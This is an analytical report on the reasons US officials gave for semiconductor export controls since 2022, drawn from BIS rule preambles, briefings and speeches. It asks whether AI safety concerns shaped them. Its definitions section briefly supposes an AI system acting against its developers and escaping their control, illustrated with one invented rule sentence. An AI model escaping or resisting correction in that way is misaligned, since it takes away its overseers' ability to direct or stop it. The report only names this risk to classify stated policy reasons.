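# The official reasons for US semiconductor export controls since 2022, and what they show about the influence of AI safety concerns

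## What are the chip rules, and where does the government state its reasons?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, mainly to China. An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

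BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which limits the purposes for which it may impose controls. The act gives the President power over exports and has him use it primarily through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The controls are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

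### How a chip comes under control

When a chip requires a licence, the exporter can still sell it if BIS, deciding together with other agencies, approves the application. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy for that kind of application, which can matter more than the requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason otherwise. Under case-by-case review, it starts without that presumption. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and changed only the review policy for exports from the United States to China and Macau. To qualify for case-by-case review, applicants must meet conditions that include testing by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

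BIS uses the Commerce Control List to decide which goods need an export licence. Each entry has a code and describes goods by their technical characteristics, so an exporter checks a chip's specifications against the entry. In the October 2022 rule, BIS (2022) added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. Each entry also lists one or more reasons for control, which are formal legal categories that determine which destinations require a licence. BIS placed the new entries under "regional stability" for China and under "anti-terrorism" for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

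These categories give little information about why BIS acted. "Regional stability" is an old heading in the regulations that covers many different concerns. A control's stated reason is the purpose that an official text or speech gives for it, which may or may not be the actual reason for the decision. For the chip rules, the stated reasons appear in prose outside the control list.

Some controls depend on how an item will be used or who the customer is. The 2022 rule covered items bound for supercomputers in China, whichever firm ordered them. It tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese chip factories, even if the equipment was not American.

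A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the scheme. One of its changes was to follow companies across borders: a firm with its headquarters in a country under a US arms embargo, China included, needs a licence for advanced chips wherever in the world it operates. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), reported that BIS had to confirm this in guidance of May 31, 2026, because a later partial rollback had left exporters unsure. ("D:5" is the regulations' code for the arms-embargoed countries.)

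Most advanced chips come out of factories in Asia, so a control on goods leaving American ports would miss nearly all of them. BIS closes that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory that has to follow these rules itself, summarised the version that BIS wrote for advanced chips in 2022. In outline, a foreign-made chip needs a US licence when three conditions hold together:

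- The chip performs at the level described in entry 3A090.
- It is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product.
- The seller knows that the chip, or a computer containing it, is bound for China. "Knows" includes being aware of a high probability, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing.

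A Taiwanese factory that makes chips with American machines therefore falls under American law even if the chips never enter the United States. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more rules that cover foreign-made products.

### Why chips matter for AI

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly as the model processes enormous amounts of text, images or code, until its outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and much of it can happen at the same time. Advanced AI chips have fast memory and thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. They also have fast links to other chips, which let a developer run many thousands of them as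 one machine.

A developer with older chips can run the same calculations, but needs more chips, more electricity and more time, and spends more of that time moving data. Governments that want to slow another country's AI development tend to restrict chips first, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies make, while algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to stop at a border.

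Developers can also use chips they don't own, because cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet. A firm in Beijing, for example, can train a model on machines in Malaysia. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers this kind of access for both training and running models. It applies above a threshold equal to roughly 570 chips of the fastest kind eligible for the January 2026 policy.

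### What a rule and its preamble look like

Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments, and then publish a final rule. BIS has instead issued most of its chip rules as interim final rules, an exception described in the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). An interim final rule takes effect without a prior proposal, usually at once, and the agency invites comments afterwards. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect on the day BIS released it and the rest within two weeks, while comments were due in December. BIS cited urgency as its reason for not using a separate ECRA procedure for new technologies, which would have required it to take public comments first.

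Every published rule has a preamble that explains the change to the law, followed by the regulatory text that makes it. According to the Office of the Federal Register, an agency uses the preamble of a final rule to state the rule's "basis and purpose": the problem it addresses, the facts and data behind it, the agency's replies to major criticisms, and its reasons for rejecting alternatives. BIS has more freedom than most agencies because ECRA exempts its rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite public comment. BIS relied on that exemption in January 2026, when it issued a final rule without a comment period.

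The AI diffusion rule, the best-known rule in the series, was never put into practice. BIS published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before the Biden administration ended. Four months later, two days before companies had to begin complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule in a BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), but the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

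The table lists the main actions by date of release or publication.

| Issuer and date | Form | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, October 7, 2022 | Interim final rule | Put advanced chips and the computers containing them under licence for China; restricted chipmaking equipment, supercomputer uses and help from Americans |
| BIS, October 25, 2023 | Interim final rule | Revised the 2022 chip controls with a new measure of performance; extended them to firms headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operate |
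| BIS, December 5, 2024 | Interim final rule, with Entity List changes | Added foreign direct product rules; refined the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| BIS, January 15, 2025 | Interim final rule (AI diffusion) | Set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips; added a control on the weights of certain advanced, unpublished AI models |
| BIS, May 13, 2025 | Press release | Announced the rescission of the AI diffusion rule and its non-enforcement in the meantime |
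| BIS, January 15, 2026 | Final rule | Replaced the presumption of denial with conditional case-by-case review for exports of H200-class and lesser chips to China and Macau |
| BIS, November 19, 2026 | Interim final rule (remote access) | Required licences for chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau; extended chip licensing to five countries with a high risk of diversion; formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule |

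The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), describes the whole series of rules as an uneven but progressive expansion, meant to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power they need for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. That may well be right, but it is a law firm's interpretation of the government's purpose rather than a reason the government stated.

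### Which statements carry most weight

Officials explain the controls in many places, with more care in some than in others. The order below reflects each document's legal force and how many people in government have to approve its wording before its release. Parts of the order are a matter of judgement.

1. Preambles. The White House's regulatory review office examines the draft of any rule that counts as "significant", as the January 2026 rule did, and other agencies often review it too. Publication in the Federal Register also gives a document evidentiary status, so that a court can admit it.
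2. Answers to comments. These appear inside the preamble of a later rule and go through the same review. BIS answered comments on the 2022 rule in the preamble of October 2023. They can be more informative than the opening pages, because the agency has to deal with arguments it did not choose.
3. Letters to companies. BIS can write to a single firm and impose a licence requirement on it immediately. The letter binds that firm as tightly as a rule would, which is the case for ranking it first. It ranks lower here because the explanation is usually brief and the public tends to learn only what the company discloses.
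4. Testimony to Congress. Officials normally clear their written statements with the White House beforehand, and lying to Congress is a crime. Their spoken answers get no such clearance.
5. Press releases. These go through a press office and are short, and their authors write them partly to persuade.
6. Speeches. A senior official's prepared text can set out a strategy at a length that no press release allows, but it has no legal effect.
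7. Public briefings. Officials speak under their own names, often without a script.
8. Background calls. Reporters may quote the speaker only as a "senior administration official", so nobody has to answer for the wording later.

The May 2025 press release does not fit this order well. Commerce told GAO that the release was only a first step towards a decision and therefore not a rule. GAO disagreed because Commerce had used the release to tell enforcement staff to stop applying the AI diffusion rule, which changed the position of every company the rule covered. GAO concluded that the release was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. GAO also noticed that Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version of the release but "initiated" one in the PDF. The difference matters for deciding whether the rule had already been rescinded. The review of a preamble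 would probably have caught this inconsistency, and a single word in a press release is weak evidence.

The agency that signs a preamble may not have written it. In the press release that accompanied the remote access rule, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy. In the rule itself, however, BIS presents the amendments and the reasons for them as its own. A preamble is good evidence of the reasons the government as a whole was willing to state officially, but weaker evidence of what any one official thought. An unguarded answer at a briefing may be better evidence of that.

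### Three claims about a rule and AI

Here, "AI safety concern" means concern about severe harm from advanced AI, regardless of who builds it. It covers misuse risk, where a person, group or state deliberately uses a model to cause serious harm, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or operators and they cannot correct it. It does not include concern that a rival country will gain an advantage through AI, even when the advantage is military and the stakes are very high.

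People who argue about the chip rules often confuse three claims. An invented sentence of rule text illustrates each one.

- The rule is about AI. "Exporters must obtain a licence for the chips in this entry, which developers use to train and operate artificial intelligence systems."
- The rule is about dangerous AI capabilities in a rival's hands. "This control will prevent countries of concern from training models that could help their armed forces design weapons or attack American computer networks."
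- The rule is about AI that is dangerous whoever builds it. "BIS is limiting the largest concentrations of computing power because a sufficiently capable model could escape the control of any developer, American or foreign."

Only a sentence like the last one states an AI safety concern. It can be told apart from the one before by asking whether the reason would still make sense if the foreign company were American. BIS has no problem with an American model that helps the American armed forces design weapons, and may want one, but an American model that nobody can control is as much of a problem as a Chinese one.

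The same harm can give rise to either kind of reason, one about a rival or one about AI safety. For example, the worry that China's military will use a model to develop biological weapons is about a rival. It is an AI safety concern if the worry is that any poorly guarded model, including one from California, could help a small group of terrorists develop them. Official sentences are often vaguer than these examples, and one that mentions "models that could enable weapons of mass destruction" without naming a user could belong to either category.

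The wording of the rules is also a poor guide to the reasons for them. In the remote access rule, BIS writes of "Super Intelligence" chips and models throughout. It explains in a footnote that, under an executive order, federal documents now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". A reader could easily mistake the rule for a response to researchers who worry about loss of control, because they have long used "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability.

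The use of export controls also encourages officials to give reasons that concern foreign buyers. BIS regulates exports and certain dealings abroad, and these rules give it no power to stop an American company from training a model at home. An official worried only about losing control of AI would still have to write a rule about foreign buyers, and would probably have to justify it by what those buyers might do.

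## What reasons did the October 2022 rule give?

In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, BIS gave three reasons for the new controls: China's military modernization, its development of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), and its human rights abuses, mainly through surveillance. BIS treated WMD development as part of military modernization. It described AI as a tool for these purposes and as a field that China intends to lead. It did not express concern that AI could be dangerous regardless of who builds it.

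### Two actions in August 2022

BIS had restricted some of the same technology two months earlier, for narrower reasons. On August 15 it published *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 governments that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. One of the four technologies was software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and in this design the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side, which lets chipmakers keep shrinking transistors to the level known as 3 nanometres and below.

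BIS explained that military and aerospace companies use such software to design complex circuits. The new transistors would make chips faster, more efficient and better able to withstand radiation, it said, which would benefit commercial products and military ones, including defence satellites. The preamble does not mention AI or China, but little can be inferred from this, since a control that 42 governments had agreed on would probably carry general reasons in any case. Alan Estevez, the Under Secretary who led BIS, was no more specific in BIS's press release, *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine* (2022), where he said that such advances could be "game changers in both the commercial and military context".

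Later that month the government restricted particular AI chips by writing to the companies that design them. The reasons for these letters are known from what the companies told investors. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Changes to US Export Policy for Certain Advanced Computer Chips* (2022), reported that officials notified Nvidia on August 26 that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. Citing Reuters, the firm added that Nvidia's competitor AMD had received similar restrictions on its MI250 chip.

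According to Nvidia's filing, quoted by the games site Shacknews in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. BIS used the same two measures in October. Officials had told Nvidia that the licence would address the risk of a "military end use" or "military end user" in China and Russia. Fortune (2022) reported that the company could lose up to $400 million in sales.

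The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) linked the Nvidia letter to section 744.21 of the EAR, which BIS can use when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion in certain countries. The reason in Nvidia's filing closely follows this test, and BIS could hardly have used the section while giving a different reason. The test concerns military uses and users, but the licence requirement covered every customer in China, including hospitals and online shops. In October BIS argued for controls that broad.

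### Military modernization

In the October preamble, BIS linked advanced chips to China's military. Advanced chips make supercomputers and other powerful systems possible, and these systems process and analyse data, sometimes with AI. BIS wrote that China uses them to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning and logistics. It said China also uses them for autonomous military systems, such as those for radar, jamming, signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other signals) and "cognitive electronic warfare", which generally refers to equipment that learns to recognise and counter enemy signals.

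BIS stated all of this as present fact and cited no source. In that passage, it named no Chinese weapon, military unit or exercise. It may have relied on classified intelligence that it could not publish, but readers outside the government have no way to check.

The part of the case about organisations is better documented. In the preamble, BIS explained why it had originally put some of the 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. The table groups all 28 by the date they were first listed.

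| First listed | Organisations | History in the October 2022 preamble |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology; supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Involvement with supercomputers that BIS believed had a role in nuclear explosive activities |
| June 2019 | Sugon; Higon; two Chengdu Haiguang companies; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Work on exascale computers (the most powerful class) and ties to military uses and users |
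| April 2021 | Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Support for China's military actors, its "destabilizing" modernization and/or its WMD programmes |
| Various dates, 2001 to 2022 | SenseTime; Megvii; Yitu; iFLYTEK; Dahua; Intellifusion; Beijing Institute of Technology; Harbin Institute of Technology; Northwestern Polytechnical University; Changsha Jingjia; New H3C Semiconductor; a research institute of the state space company CASC | None |

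These histories carry some weight because a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, votes on each addition to the list. It needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation is involved in activities against American interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. But BIS mostly reported the committee's conclusions without the facts behind them. The histories support the claim that these bodies work with the Chinese military. Because they are about supercomputing and chip design, they offer little support for the claim that the military uses AI to plan operations or jam radar.

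BIS made a small error in the preamble when it wrote that all 28 organisations joined the list between 2015 and 2021. Its own table dates Northwestern Polytechnical University to 2001 and the CASC institute to August 2022. BIS also declared that the October rule was not a "significant regulatory action", because it concerned a military or foreign affairs function. This exempted the rule from the usual White House review, although the August rule had counted as significant. White House staff may well have read the October draft anyway.

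### Weapons of mass destruction

BIS offered more evidence about nuclear weapons than about anything else. The most specific evidence was its 2015 finding about the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. The university had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which BIS said "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The word "believed" leaves some doubt, and the finding was already seven years old. BIS added that organizations like those it listed in 2021 have computing facilities for designing hypersonic missiles, space planes, stealth technology and nuclear weapons.

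The second item is the US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment of April 2021. BIS quoted its judgement that China would continue the fastest nuclear expansion in its history and intended to at least double its stockpile within a decade. The assessment also said that China would field a "triad" (nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air) and was building missile forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate.

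The passages that BIS quoted are strong evidence that China is building more nuclear weapons, but they contain nothing about chips. BIS made that connection itself, writing that the controlled chipmaking equipment produces advanced chips that "can be used" in such weapons, which is a claim only about what is possible. Many weapons run on older chips, and a larger arsenal does not obviously need the newest ones. BIS's best argument is that faster chips can handle the enormous calculations that weapons designers need to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles.

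To support that answer, BIS cited its own August rule on gate-all-around transistors. In August it had written that the transistors' gains in speed would help satellites, and in October it wrote that the same gains were critical for WMD. The transistors had not changed in those two months, but BIS now had to justify a control on the activities of "US persons", which the law allows only for WMD and a few other purposes. The stated reason fairly clearly changed to meet a different legal requirement.

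### Surveillance and human rights

BIS explained the human rights reason in one sentence. It wrote that China uses advanced AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights" to monitor and track its citizens. BIS cited no source and described no place, programme or group of victims.

The omission is odd because BIS already had evidence. Six of the twelve organisations whose history the preamble leaves out are SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFLYTEK, Dahua and Intellifusion, which sell facial recognition, speech recognition, cameras and similar products. BIS had put all six on the Entity List in 2019 and 2020 over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in western China. Their cases would have supported the claim better than anything in the preamble. The rule mentions Xinjiang only in the Entity List table, as part of Dahua's address.

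The human rights reason had some legal effect. BIS applied a presumption of denial to most licence applications because the items might be used against American interests, and it counted the observance of human rights "throughout the world" among those interests. An official could in principle refuse a chip sale because the buyer made surveillance systems, without showing any military connection.

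Of the three reasons, this one is closest to a concern about the misuse of AI. But in that sentence BIS objected only to the Chinese government's conduct, not to mass surveillance in general. It did not argue that AI surveillance tools were dangerous in themselves, and it applied the new human rights test only to exports to China.

### The argument from military-civil fusion

All three reasons concern what the Chinese state does with chips, yet the controls apply to private companies and universities as well. BIS bridged the gap with an argument about military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the armed forces. It made the argument in the part of the preamble on chipmaking, roughly as follows:

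1. Americans already needed a licence to support certain weapons programmes abroad, but generally only if they knew that their work contributed to one.
2. China spends heavily on removing the barriers between its civilian and military sectors.
3. This makes it harder to tell which goods are for weapons, so fewer Americans have the knowledge that triggers the old requirement, and the old controls catch less.
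4. BIS therefore requires a licence for help to any factory in China that makes chips above a certain technical level, even if the American cannot determine what the chips are for.

Under the new control, whether an American needs a licence depends on a location and a level of technology. It no longer depends on who the final user is.

Thea Kendler, the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration at BIS, gave a fuller version of this argument to one of the bureau's advisory committees on November 2 and extended it to supercomputers (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). She said that China was creating an "ecosystem" in which outsiders struggle to distinguish ordinary trade from trade that will end up with the military. For this reason, the controls on chip factories and supercomputers covered everyone in China above the thresholds, whether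 or not they were on the Entity List. She also referred to the potential threat from "any use" of these technologies. This goes further than the preamble, because on that view BIS would not need to suspect a particular user.

The argument is reasonable, because a rule that depends on the seller's knowledge will not work well if the seller cannot find out where a chip will end up. But the argument also depends on facts about diversion, and BIS gave few. To justify a separate control on Chinese chip designs, it cited the "historical precedent" of such chips going to the Chinese military, without naming a case. It may have meant Phytium, a chip developer it singled out elsewhere in the preamble. It gave no example of a private Chinese company that bought American AI chips and passed them to the military.

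BIS also made an exception that only partly fits the argument. It promised case-by-case review for chip factories in China owned by companies from the US or certain friendly countries, in which it would consider their customers and compliance plans. BIS evidently believed it could tell civilian from military customers when it trusted the factory's owner. This makes sense if the problem is that Chinese companies do not provide reliable information, but less sense if the Chinese state can take what it wants from any factory on its territory.

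The argument also has no obvious limit. China's armed forces could benefit from civilian cars, batteries and phones too, and military-civil fusion cannot explain why BIS chose a particular chip speed as the threshold. Still, the argument matters for judging the influence of AI safety concerns. An official who accepts that any Chinese AI company might serve the army can justify restricting the whole Chinese AI industry on military grounds, without believing that AI itself is dangerous.

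### How AI appears in the preamble

BIS named AI in four places, all in the part of the preamble on chips and supercomputers:

- Advanced chips and supercomputers can improve the processing and analysis of data, including through AI applications.
- China has announced that it intends to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- China uses AI surveillance tools against its citizens.
- BIS intends to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for uses contrary to American interests.

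In the first and third passages, AI is a means to some other end. The second is harder to interpret, because BIS did not explain why Chinese leadership in AI would be a problem. It mentioned China's goal of leading in AI alongside the country's progress in supercomputing, then turned to military uses. BIS may have cited the goal as evidence that China would soon have powerful systems, or as a concern in itself.

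The fourth place matters most, because there BIS made China's development of AI a target of the controls. The phrase about uses contrary to American interests does very little in practice to limit this aim to harmful applications. A chip that trains a translation model can also train a targeting model, and by BIS's own argument nobody outside China can reliably tell which a buyer has in mind. BIS could not slow only harmful AI development, so it restricted the chips for harmful and harmless uses alike.

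The preamble lacks the vocabulary of AI safety, including the words "frontier", "safety" and "accident". "Alignment", which AI researchers use for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, occurs once, in a remark about a paragraph heading. "Control" occurs throughout, but always refers to the government's restrictions on goods and activities, never to people's ability to direct or stop an AI system. Officials rarely used "frontier" for AI before 2023, so its absence means little. The lack of any reference to accidents or unsafe systems is more informative, because researchers had been writing about both for years.

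BIS came closest to discussing AI safety when it mentioned China's autonomous military systems. It was concerned that better chips would make these systems faster and more accurate, and it did not raise the danger that a weapon acting on its own could make a mistake. Every harm the preamble describes comes from a system that does what its Chinese operators want.

### The press release and the briefing

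BIS's press release of October 7, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), summarized the preamble's reasons. Estevez said that his "north star" was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications away from China's military, intelligence and security services. Kendler cited China's goal for 2030 and said that China was using these capabilities for surveillance and to modernize its military.

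The release also lists, among BIS's earlier actions, "company-specific restrictions" on chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications", a phrase that is not in the rule. These restrictions are almost certainly the ones in the August letters. Nvidia had reported a purely military reason for its letter, whereas BIS now identified the chips by their importance for AI. The two descriptions are compatible, but the second suggests that officials had chosen the chips for what they could do in AI and then justified the restriction by who might use them.

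BIS's *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the rule's purpose in one sentence, which covers WMD, military modernization and human rights abuses but does not mention AI. The notice named Estevez and Kendler as speakers for the October 13 briefing call. The text that BIS later published contains only Kendler's remarks, and the trade publication AJOT quoted only Kendler in its report on the call. The bureau's list of documents on the rule, BIS's *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022), includes a talk Estevez gave two weeks later at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The transcript is CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

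AI had a much larger part in the briefing than in the preamble. Kendler (2022), in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, presented China's work on AI as a clear illustration of the concerns behind the controls. She quoted a federal commission that had called AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology" and a competitive advantage in any field, civilian or military. She then listed almost the same military uses as the preamble. But where BIS had written in the preamble that China was already using advanced computer systems in these ways, Kendler said that chips and supercomputers "allow AI to be used" in them. Her claim was about what AI can do, which needs less evidence than a claim about what China was already doing.

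Kendler also gave a reason that is not in the preamble. She said the rule was based partly on the concern that AI could create and spread disinformation that would undermine democratic governance and cause social unrest. She mentioned WMD only as something BIS had long tried to prevent, and on November 2 she left them out of her explanation altogether. This fits the view that WMD featured so prominently in the preamble partly for legal reasons.

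When a questioner asked which parameters of AI BIS had considered, Kendler replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence". This was a sensible way to write a rule, because a customs officer can check a chip's specifications but not what someone will later train on it. It also meant that BIS never had to state which kinds of AI it was worried about. Kendler declined to say whether BIS had sent the letters to Nvidia and AMD, although both companies had announced the restrictions.

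Most importantly, she added that the United States should no longer settle for a "relative" advantage in advanced chips and should keep "as large of a lead as possible", a goal she took from a September speech by Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor. She said the new measures were meant to achieve that lead. AJOT opened its report with the remark. Three weeks later Kendler insisted that BIS had based the rule on national security and foreign policy, "not economic considerations". Both statements can be true if the lead matters for military reasons, but a policy of keeping the largest possible lead would restrict China's civilian industry either way.

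BIS did not mention a US lead in the preamble. It came closest in the part on chipmaking, where it wrote that China's ability to produce advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to American interests. The objection there, as in Kendler's remark, is to a Chinese capability, regardless of how China uses it.

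## What did officials say in speeches that the rules did not?

In speeches, Biden administration officials said the chip controls were meant to keep the United States as far ahead of China as possible in a few key technologies, a reason BIS had left out of the October 2022 preamble. They also said repeatedly that they did not want to hold back China's economy. These positions are hard to reconcile, and critics concluded that officials were using security to disguise a policy of economic containment. From 2023 the same officials spoke more about the dangers of AI, but usually when discussing policies other than the chip controls.

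### Sullivan's case for the largest possible lead

Sullivan announced the new aim on September 16, 2022, three weeks after officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence for China and three weeks before BIS released the rule. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organisation concerned with AI and American competitiveness. His prepared text, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), divided technology strategy into four parts: investing in research and industry, attracting scientific talent, protecting American advantages (which included export controls), and working with allies.

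Sullivan argued that a few technologies would matter far more than the rest. Citing the Pareto principle, he imagined 80 percent of American success depending on 20 percent of technologies. He picked out three families of technology: computing (chips, quantum information systems and AI), biotechnology, and clean energy. He called them "force multipliers", a military term for things that make existing forces more effective. Faster chips, for example, help people design drugs, missiles and the next generation of chips. He said leadership in each family was "a national security imperative", using the phrase broadly enough to cover clean energy.

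On export controls, he said Washington had been content with "relative" advantages over competitors, on a "sliding scale" that required staying only "a couple of generations ahead". (A generation is one step in chipmaking technology.) He no longer thought this was enough, and said the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and memory chips, which store the data. He said the strategic environment had changed and the United States faced a competitor determined to overtake it and willing to spend almost without limit.

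Sullivan went straight on to the sanctions against Russia. He said they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, which showed that export controls could be more than preventive. They could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries and weakening their forces over time. He did not say he would use them this way against China, but listeners in Beijing could easily have inferred this from the order of the speech.

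### Why a lead is a broader aim than denying military uses

The aim of keeping as large a lead as possible over China can justify restricting chips that have no connection to weapons, even an indirect one. If the government only wanted to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons, a chip that was certain to stay in a hospital would be harmless. But that chip matters for the lead, because it helps Chinese programmers gain experience and Chinese AI companies win customers. Seeking a lead also has no natural end point, since one more restriction could always add to it. Intelligence agencies might be able to establish that an army lacks a certain chip, but nobody can establish that a lead is as large as possible.

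The change also affects how a threshold should move over time. Suppose American companies are at generation 10 and a sliding scale allows China generation 8. When the Americans reach generation 11, China may have generation 9. If the limit stays at 8 instead, the gap grows to three generations, and then to four when they reach generation 12. BIS chose a fixed limit. Paul Scharre of CNAS asked Estevez in October 2022 whether the threshold for chips would rise as technology advanced, and Estevez answered that he expected to be "standing on that floor", according to the CNAS transcript. The rule at first covered less than 1 percent of chips sold, but with a fixed cap the range of controlled items was bound to grow, according to *Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

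A fixed limit does not prove the broader aim, though. An official interested only in weapons might also refuse to raise the limit, because a chip that can help to model a nuclear explosion in 2022 will still be able to do so in 2032. The controls on chipmaking are better evidence of the broader aim. Gregory Allen, who directed the AI governance project at CSIS, pointed out in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. BIS restricted equipment for that existing production line as well as for anything better. Allen concluded that Washington had gone beyond keeping two generations ahead and was trying to push China's technology below its current level.

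At CNAS, Estevez said the United States was no longer trying to stay two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead". Taken literally, that is a less ambitious aim than the old policy's, but he probably meant to repeat what Sullivan had said, since he was answering an unscripted question and had just credited the point to Sullivan. Kendler said at the October 13 briefing that the new measures sought the largest possible lead. Her statement is better evidence of the aim because she was reading from a prepared text about the rule itself.

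### How officials presented the rule in its first week

The White House and Commerce briefed reporters on the rule in a background call on October 6, the day before its release. Press accounts of the call mostly describe how the controls would work. Reuters' *US aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules* (Nellis, Freifeld and Alper, 2022) reported officials as saying that many of the measures were meant to stop foreign firms from selling advanced chips to China or supplying tools to make them there. This explains the immediate purpose of the measures but not why the US wanted to keep the chips from China.

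An official on the call admitted that the controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join, and added that "we risk harming U.S. technology leadership" if foreign competitors could keep selling. The official was treating American leadership as something to protect, even from the controls if necessary.

The New York Times' *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, which Energy Bulletin reposted, described the package as designed largely to slow Chinese military programmes that use supercomputers to model nuclear blasts, guide hypersonic weapons and run surveillance networks. But the reporters didn't attribute this description to the officials, so it isn't evidence of what the officials said on the call.

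On October 12 Sullivan spoke at Georgetown University to launch the National Security Strategy, the administration's general statement of its foreign policy. The White House published the speech as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy* (2022). Mitch Ambrose of the American Institute of Physics called Sullivan an architect of the chip controls in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (2022), so Sullivan's account deserves some weight. Sullivan said that the restrictions rested on "straightforward national security concerns", because the technologies go into weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance. The preamble has a similar list.

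Sullivan referred back to the September speech as a plan to preserve American and allied technological leadership "for generations to come", but he did not repeat the phrase about the largest possible lead. He also introduced the slogan that officials would use for the rest of the administration, "small yard, high fence", meaning tight protection for a small number of technologies. He said the yard had to contain the "chokepoints for foundational technologies", the steps in production that a rival cannot easily do without. By that test, a technology belongs in the yard because much else depends on it, whether or not it has a particular military use.

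### The denials

Officials began to deny an economic motive almost as soon as the rule came out. At the October 13 briefing, Kendler endorsed the largest possible lead, but later said that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to affect commerce as little as possible. AJOT reported that she was trying to calm investors. Two weeks later, Estevez said at CNAS that the rule was not about the "economic destruction of China" and that his bureau's actions were "purely about national security".

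Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen made the broadest denial of an economic motive in April 2023, in a speech at Johns Hopkins University on the economic relationship with China. She said in *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* that security measures, including export controls, were not designed to win a competitive economic advantage or "stifle China's economic and technological modernization". She accepted that they might have economic effects but said that security and values were the only motives. She also argued that a growing China that followed international rules would be good for the United States, and that fully separating the two economies would be a disaster for both.

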